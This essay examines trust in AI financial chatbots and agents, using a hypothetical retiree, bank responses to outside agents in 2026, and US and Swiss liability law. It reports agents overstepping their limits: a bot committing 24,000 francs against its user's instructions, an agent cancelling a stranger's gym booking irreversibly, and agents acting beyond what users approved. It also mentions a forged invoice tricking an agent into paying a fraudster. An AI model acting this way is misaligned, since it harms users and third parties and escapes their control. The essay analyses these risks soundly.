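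The experiment compared the chatbots with a human expert only in the first conversation. The expert identified 85% of the preferences on average and the chatbots 70%. They did equally well with investors who wanted growth, but with risk-takers the expert identified 89% and the chatbots 53%, about what guessing would achieve. Only three participants per story talked to the expert, and none of them went on to discuss shares with the expert. The experiment therefore can't show whether people choose better investments after talking to a human adviser.

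Human advisers are an imperfect standard. Congress passed the 1940 Act to stop abuses by human advisers, and Legal 500 notes that the SEC's examiners issued an alert about economic conflicts at advisory firms as recently as June 2026. Human advice also costs money. If Maria's $200,000 earned 5% a year before fees and she left it untouched for 20 years, it would grow to about $521,000 in a fund charging 0.1%. An honest adviser who put her in that fund and charged 1% a year would leave her with about $430,000. A free chatbot that steered her into a fund charging 1.5% would leave her with about $398,000. A free, honest chatbot could save her about $91,000 compared with the honest adviser, unless he earned his fee in another way, such as by talking her out of selling everything in a crash.

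### Whether clients can tell good advice from bad

Maria can benefit from that saving only if she can tell the honest chatbot from the other one. Participants tried each version and rated it on a seven-point scale for qualities such as usefulness and competence. The personalised chatbot helped them more than the plain one, but they rated it significantly higher on only one of seven questions, the one about whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed. Both versions scored 5.69 on trust in competence.

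The lack of significant differences is weak evidence because the group had only 29 people, the minimum the researchers had calculated they needed. The difference in quality was also fairly small across the whole group, so people may have had little to notice. The result is more worrying for those whose preferences the chatbot had understood. The advice helped these participants far more than the plain version did, but their trust in its competence was almost the same (5.86 against 5.81).

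The results for personality are worse still, and Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the adviser that served them worse. People's rankings were further from the expert's after using the extroverted chatbot than after using the conscientious one, yet they were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 against 4.89). When both versions had understood the investor, people also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted one.

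The difference in advice, 0.12 against 0.26, is modest given that about 30 people each ranked only four companies. The two personalities also differed in five traits at once, so people may have liked the first chatbot's warmth or disliked the second one's anxiety. Even so, a firm that chose its chatbot's personality by customer ratings could easily end up with the worse adviser without intending any harm.

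People tend to lose trust in an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. This may not protect them in investing, because the harm from an unsuitable fund can look like bad luck for decades. Clients may abandon a good chatbot over a trivial error but keep using a charming one that is costing them money.

Maria knows more than any adviser about what she wants. Since the participants did worst when the chatbot had misunderstood them, she should ask it to write out her goals before it recommends anything. She should also ask for plain language, because people who misunderstand "value share" will not notice when it is the wrong term. She can correct a statement like "You could accept losing $40,000 in a bad year." This would catch the kind of mistake that did the most harm in the experiment, but it would not reveal whether the firm gains from the recommendation.

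### What the four positions imply for Maria

Ryan would tell Maria to rely on the chatbot only where she has reason to expect it to be right, and to save her trust for people. Sandra Matz, a psychologist at Columbia Business School, gave CBS News a related warning about personal information. People may keep a secret because they would feel guilty about sharing it, she said, but an agent has no guilt to stop it. Maria could therefore use the chatbot to explain terms and prepare questions, and take the final decision to a human adviser. Ryan could also accept the experiment's findings without giving up his view, because the question that measured "emotional trust" asked whether people felt content about relying on the adviser, and someone can be content to rely on a car without trusting it in his sense.

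For Nguyen, it matters more why Maria stops questioning the chatbot. If she stops because it is cheerful, she is judging its advice by its manner. She could reasonably stop checking its explanations of ordinary terms, because she would probably notice a mistake from her other reading. She should keep questioning its choice of funds, because she might not discover a mistake there until she was too old to make up the loss.

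Those who think machines can have obligations would look at the role the chatbot takes on. If it acts as an adviser, the duties of care and loyalty describe in some detail what it should do, and Maria can judge it by that standard even if the law applies it only to firms. An account based only on functions would help her less with a chatbot built to sell.

If trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it, Maria should find out whether a registered advisory firm accepts the chatbot's recommendations as its own. If so, the firm owes her care and loyalty, and she can trust it to meet those duties or complain if it doesn't. But suppose the terms of service state that nothing the chatbot writes is financial advice, even though it collects her age and savings and recommends what to buy. The provider is inviting her to treat the chatbot as an adviser while refusing an adviser's obligations.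 She could still use it to look up fees, but she would have no reason to think that anyone had committed to putting her interests first.

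## AI agents with authority over money

If a chatbot gives Maria a bad recommendation, she loses no money unless she follows it, and she may notice the mistake first. An agent with access to her accounts could make the same mistake and act on it, making a payment or a sale while she is asleep. She may be unable to get the money back, and she and her bank may disagree about whether she authorised the payment.

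### Gaps in an instruction

Nobody can write an instruction that covers everything. Suppose Maria tells her agent to earn more interest on her idle cash. It moves $15,000 from her checking account to a savings account that pays 4% but requires 30 days' notice for withdrawals. Her $8,000 property tax is due the following week, and the payment fails. She never told the agent which cash was idle, so it had to guess. A human adviser could have made the same guess, but he would probably have asked her to sign the transfer, and she might then have remembered the tax.

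The Star's *AI agents they're fun they're useful* (2026), an article from The New York Times, reports the case of Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small company in San Francisco, who wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January he asked an AI bot to arrange it and went to bed. The bot found people connected with the event, sent them text messages and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, against Heyneman's instructions.

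The bot needed only a way to send messages to make that commitment, so a spending limit on Heyneman's bank card would not have stopped it. The businessman presumably could not see Heyneman's instructions to the bot. If a court treated the bot as Heyneman's tool, as DeMott's account of American agency law suggests, it might treat the bot's messages as his own.

Some actions also can't be undone. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a morning class. By his account, it cancelled the booking of the person at the front of the waiting list, then told him it couldn't put that person back. Many financial transactions are similarly hard to reverse. Maria can dispute a card purchase, but she usually can't recall an instant transfer, and nobody will reverse a sale of shares just because the price later rose.

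An agent that asked before every action would avoid most of this, but Maria would soon stop reading the requests. If the agent makes 25 payments a month and one in 100 is wrong, she will see a wrong one about every four months, after approving 99 good ones. The agent would do better to ask only when an action is large, unusual or hard to reverse.

### Access, permission and approval

People often mean different things when they argue about whether an agent's act was "authorised". An agent has access if it is technically able to use an account, for instance because it has the password. It has permission if someone entitled to decide has allowed it to do a certain kind of thing. Approval is consent to one act, such as paying the county $8,000 on Tuesday. Maria and her bank can each give or refuse permission, and they may disagree.

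| What happens | Maria's permission | The bank's permission | Maria's approval of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads her balance through a connection the bank accepts | Yes | Yes | No |
| It logs in with her password and pays the usual water bill | Yes | No | No |
| It has her password to review her spending, but moves $15,000 | For the review only | No | No |
| It prepares the tax payment, and she confirms it in the bank's app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
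| A thief steals her password and empties the account | No | No | No |

The agent or thief has full access in three of these cases, and the bank may see the same login each time. Access is therefore very weak evidence of what Maria wanted.

In *When AI Agents Pay*, Ruggle classifies payments by who decides on them and who executes them. A person may approve what an AI system recommends, or an AI system may carry out what a person has decided. In what Ruggle calls an agentic payment, the system both decides and executes within limits the customer has set. A customer who asks for a hotel in Geneva next week for no more than 700 francs has authorized a payment without knowing the hotel or the price. Agents save people the most time on these payments because nobody has to approve each one, but that also means nobody sees a mistake before the money leaves.

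### The dispute of October 2026

American banks began arguing publicly about AI agents' access to money after Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can connect to people's bank accounts. On 22 October, Axios reported that major banks had found unapproved agents working inside customers' accounts. Madison Mills, Axios's AI reporter, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. In others, agents appeared to have done things their users had never approved, such as calling a bank to complain. She said the agents were not hacking or draining accounts.

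The claim that agents went beyond their instructions comes from unnamed sources cited by Axios. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Reuters separately confirmed, also through unnamed sources, that banks were blocking agents, but only Axios reported that agents had exceeded their instructions. Axios did not say how many accounts were affected or identify any confirmed loss. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* likewise found no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

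The phone calls are also hard to judge without knowing what the customers had asked for. If a customer told an agent to "sort out this charge", ringing the bank might be a reasonable way to do it, even if the call surprised her.

The banks' own responses are better documented. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* shows that most had started before the Axios report.

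| Bank or broker | Response to outside agents | What customers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refused to let them act inside accounts | Share balances through approved data services |
| Citigroup | Barred them from logging in or making transactions | Share limited data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked unauthorised agents | Wait for planned connections that read data but cannot move money |
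| Morgan Stanley | Blocked them, according to unnamed sources | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | Wrote new terms that put the risk on the customer | Use an agent, unless the bank cuts it off |

A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, so its block was a precaution. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, sounded more alarmed. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he told investors, as quoted in Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. He was worried about what might happen and did not present "thousands" as a count.

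Schwab was blocking AI agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to its chief executive, Rick Wurster, National Law Review reports. In Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, he says "it's not many", because he thinks people aren't using agents that way in their financial lives. The number is tiny for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, but it leaves out any agents that Schwab failed to recognise.

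### Sacks's distinction

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House's AI czar, objected to how Axios had reported the story. He distinguished "user-authorized agents", to which customers had given their passwords, from "true unauthorized/rogue agents" that could amount to cyberattacks. He thought most of the activity was of the first kind and harmless, although it might break the banks' terms. Gulf News reports that a banking source made a similar point to Reuters, saying that an agent's activity is not automatically unauthorised if the account holder handed over her login details.

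Sacks is right that sharing a password with an assistant is not a cyberattack. But his distinction classifies agents by how they gained access to an account, and customers lose money because of what an agent does with that access. Heyneman's bot was a user-authorised agent, and it still made a commitment he had told it not to make. If Maria gave an agent her password to review her spending and it moved $15,000, that agent would also be user-authorised.

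His practical advice partly addresses this. He put full access with a customer's password in "a different risk category", and in a longer extract in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) he called read-only access a sensible interim step. He also praised American Express for offering an approved connection that lets Muse users grant, limit and revoke access. Such a connection gives the agent its own credential, so the card company can limit the agent without limiting the customer.

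National Law Review explains that an agent that logs in with a customer's password has all her powers, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. Mother Jones reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell authorised agents from rogue ones. If the customer later disputed a payment, the bank's records might show only that she had logged in and made it herself.

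### The banks' own interest

Banks have a good security reason to keep out agents that use borrowed passwords, but they also have a financial one. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move people's money out of checking accounts, which pay roughly 0.1% on average, into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. If Maria keeps $20,000 in checking, she earns about $20 a year. At 4% she would earn $800, and most of the difference goes to her bank.

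Banks are also building their own tools. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* mentions a JPMorgan service called Smart Cash, which moves spare cash automatically, and a Schwab assistant called Charley. A bank's own agent might be safer than an outside one, since the bank can see what it does, but it might also be less likely to send Maria's $20,000 to a rival bank.

We can tell which reason matters more by watching what the banks do when the security problem gets easier. Suppose an outside agent had its own credential, a $5,000 limit and a full record of its actions. A bank worried mainly about security should let that agent transfer money to another bank. If it let the agent pay bills but not move savings to a better rate at another bank, it would more likely be trying to keep the deposits.

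### Warnings and new terms

By November the argument had moved from blocking agents to deciding who pays for their mistakes. Ally Bank warned customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause large losses, and Chase warned customers that they might not be able to reverse authorised transactions, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Citigroup changed its online agreement to make customers responsible for what their outside agents do. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citizens and PNC made similar changes, and Google and Anthropic introduced tools that can read financial data without spending money.

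JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are as broad as any. Giving an agent access (see the table above) counts as approving everything it later does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account, and the bank is working on rules for who would be liable for payments that AI authorises, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

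The position could change again, because US regulators are rewriting a rule that could decide whether agents get official access to customers' bank data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the rule in 2024, requiring banks to share customers' data with third parties the customers had authorised, but a federal court stopped the agency from enforcing it. The open questions include who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access.

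### Who bears the loss in American law

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a bank's terms cannot waive the rights the Act gives consumers. The Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what a person can lose through an unauthorised electronic transfer. If a thief takes Maria's debit card and spends $8,000, she loses at most $50, provided she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, and more if she does not report the transfers within 60 days after they appear on a statement. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

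The Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. For example, the commentary makes her fully liable for transfers by a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave.

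Software is not a person under these rules, so a payment that Maria's agent made with her password can be classified in two ways. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the payment, and it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised payment. If the company running the agent initiated it, she gave that company the means of access, and the exclusion applies. Either way, if the agent sends $8,000 to the wrong account, she probably can't make her bank treat the payment as unauthorised.

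I doubt she would succeed by arguing that she allowed the agent only to look at her accounts. The exclusion depends on whether she handed over the means of access, regardless of why. The commentary's example does not quite fit her case, though, because it involves someone who had authority to make some transfers.

If a criminal steals Maria's password from the app company and logs in himself, the transfer looks unauthorised under the Act because she never gave him the password. The bank's terms cannot take away her protection, and if the case goes to court, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. TechRadar therefore goes too far in describing Citigroup's customers as fully at fault even if someone hacks the agent. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* also goes too far in suggesting that the Act leaves users with little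 hope of a refund because they gave an agent access to their accounts.

The hardest case is a forged invoice that tricks the agent into paying a fraudster. The fraudster never had the account holder's password; the agent had it and was working for her. If the agent is her tool, she is in much the same position as someone who falls for a scam and sends the money herself, and the Act generally does not protect people in that position. A court could instead decide that the fraudster initiated the payment by taking control of the agent, and the Act's text does not settle which reading is right.

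If Maria stops using an agent, she should tell her bank as well as deleting the app and changing her password, because the exclusion ends when the bank has notice that she no longer authorises transfers by the other person. She may also have a claim against the app company, since the Act mainly governs her dealings with the bank.

### Switzerland's approach

Ruggle explains that a customer in Switzerland can validly authorise a payment in advance, as people have long done with standing orders. But a standing order fixes the amount, recipient and dates, so carrying it out requires no decision. An AI agent chooses some or all of these. It cannot hold legal authority itself, because Swiss law does not treat it as a person. Lawyers therefore have to ask when an instruction it generated counts as the customer's own.

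For Ruggle, the answer depends mainly on the mandate, the limits the customer set. Suppose the agent looking for a hotel in Geneva books one for 900 francs when the customer's limit was 700. Under the American exclusion, she would probably bear the cost if she had handed over her password, however clearly she had stated the limit. Under Ruggle's approach, she could at least argue that she hadn't authorised the booking, though she might still lose if the bank had no way of knowing about the limit.

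That makes it important for the bank to see the mandate. In May 2026 Mastercard and three Swiss card companies carried out what Ruggle describes as Switzerland's first authenticated purchase by an AI agent, using the customer's prior consent, strong authentication and set controls. If the 700-franc limit is set in the payment system, the system can refuse the 900-franc booking and prevent a later dispute.

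### Agents that trade

Much of Maria's $200,000 may be in funds and shares. Even the American rules on unauthorised transfers, in Regulation E, do not apply to transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If her agent put $100,000 into one volatile share and the price halved, she would have to look for a remedy in securities law or her contracts.

In June 2026, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins to ask for the agency's view of AI agents that trade or give advice on brokerage platforms. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, they asked about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities, market integrity and "the accountability of AI developers". The letter is not evidence that agents have harmed investors.

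A broker's responsibilities are unclear when an outside AI agent chooses shares for a retail client. The broker's main duty to act in the client's best interest applies when it recommends something. When clients place their own orders, the broker mostly just carries them out. The broker could therefore say that it recommended nothing, and the agent's developer could say that it is not a broker. The case is simpler if a registered adviser runs the agent, because the adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty.

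AI agents could threaten market integrity if many of them make the same trade at once. If 10,000 clients use agents built on one model, and a false headline leads each agent to sell $20,000 of the same share, $200 million of sell orders could arrive within seconds. Human investors panic too, but they read the headline at different times and reason about it in different ways.

That month, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the same committee, questioned whether there was enough "legal certainty" for payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

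Robinhood, an online broker, already offers accounts for AI agents. The accounts keep the agent's money separate, set limits and include a switch that stops the agent, but the customer still bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The switch helps only if the customer notices a problem in time, while keeping the agent's money separate protects her other money even when she isn't watching.

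### How many people want to delegate

There is little good evidence on how willing people are to let an agent handle their money. In a PYMNTS survey, 37% of the people classed as AI "power users" said they turn to AI first when they deal with their money or their bank, but some of them may never have let it spend anything. The figure also covers only power users, so if one adult in ten were a power user and nobody else used AI this way, it would amount to 3.7% of adults. PYMNTS writes for the payments industry, which would gain from purchases by agents, so it has a reason to report demand for such purchases.

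Consumers in the PYMNTS research wanted an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase. That suggests many would accept an agent that prepares payments but not one that makes them without approval. Wurster's remark that few people use agents in their financial lives is consistent with this, though his firm sells a competing assistant and so has an interest in saying it.

A more informative study could give each participant $100 of real money, let them choose how much to entrust to an AI agent to invest, and promise half of them a refund of any loss. If people with the promise entrusted $80 on average and the others $30, most of the difference would come from the refund, since everyone had the same agent. Surveys that ask whether people "trust AI with their money" can't separate trust in the agent from protection against loss.

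### Maria's decision

Suppose the agent is worth $1,000 a year to Maria, in better interest, fewer late fees and time saved. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that it loses everything it can reach. Her expected loss is the chance of the disaster times the amount she would not get back:

| Arrangement | Most she can lose | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus expected loss | Chance of disaster at which she breaks even |
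|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to all $200,000 | $200,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 | 0.5% |
| Access to all $200,000, with 90% reimbursed | $20,000 | $200 | +$800 | 5% |
| Access to $5,000, with no reimbursement | $5,000 | $50 | +$950 | 20% |

The agent is equally likely to fail in every row. On these figures, full access is not worth the risk, but either a refund or a limit makes delegation reasonable without making the agent more trustworthy. With the $5,000 limit, Maria could use the agent without watching it closely, even if she thought it quite unreliable.

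The limited agent may be less useful. If most of the $1,000 comes from moving large balances to better accounts, an agent limited to $5,000 might be worth only $200 a year. That is still more than $50, and the agent could recommend larger moves for her to make herself.

A limit works only if the agent cannot break it. If Maria gives the agent her password and tells it to spend no more than $5,000, it can still reach $200,000, and the top row applies. She needs a separate account with $5,000 in it, and she should turn off any feature that refills the account from her savings. If the account refilled with $5,000 every week, the agent could lose all her savings in less than a year.

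Reimbursement moves the loss to someone else without making it smaller. Whoever promised to repay 90% would expect to pay out $1,800 a year for Maria alone. If they charged her that much for the promise, the agent would cost her more than it was worth. If the promise were free, she would benefit, but there would still be an overall loss, because the agent destroys an average of $2,000 a year to produce a benefit of $1,000.

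Over time, though, liability could make the agent safer. If the app company had 10,000 clients like Maria and had to repay 90% of their losses, it would expect to pay $18 million a year. It would then be worth spending $5 million to halve the chance of a disaster, because that would save the company $9 million. If the clients bore the losses, it would have much less reason to spend the money.

### What the sum leaves out

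An expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing $200,000 as equivalent to losing $2,000 for certain, and for a woman of 64 it isn't. Suppose the agent were worth $3,000 a year, so that full access came out $1,000 ahead. Suppose also that she has a pension worth $100,000 that the agent cannot touch. One common way to represent how much wealth matters to someone is to take its logarithm, so that each further dollar matters less. Full access is then slightly worse than having no agent:

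$$0.99 \ln(303{,}000) + 0.01 \ln(103{,}000) < \ln(300{,}000)$$

The small chance of ruin outweighs the larger expected gain, and it would do so by more if she had no pension.

The refund has the same problem, because "90% reimbursement" could mean two things. It could mean that she is certain to get back 90% of any loss, so the most she can lose is $20,000. Or it could mean that she has a 90% chance of getting everything back and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Her expected loss is $200 in both cases, but in the second she has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing all her savings. A promise from a company that might go bankrupt is closer to the second. Even a full refund could arrive too late to pay the property tax.

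A 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to an 18% chance over 20 years, if the years are independent. But the agent will change in that time, and Maria's 1% is a guess. One year without a disaster would hardly help her check it, since even an agent with a 5% yearly risk would usually avoid one for a year.

With the $5,000 limit, delegation is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of losing the whole $5,000 is below 20%. She does not need a precise estimate of that chance, because hers could be wrong by a factor of ten and she would still benefit from delegating.

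But the limit covers only what the agent can pay. Heyneman's bot ran up its 24,000 francs by making promises, and an agent with access to Maria's email account could do the same even if its own account held only $5,000. It could also pass her details to a fraudster, or harm other people, as the gym agent harmed the person at the front of the queue. Her sum leaves out all of these losses. If she wants $5,000 to be the most she can lose, she also has to stop the agent from making agreements in her name.
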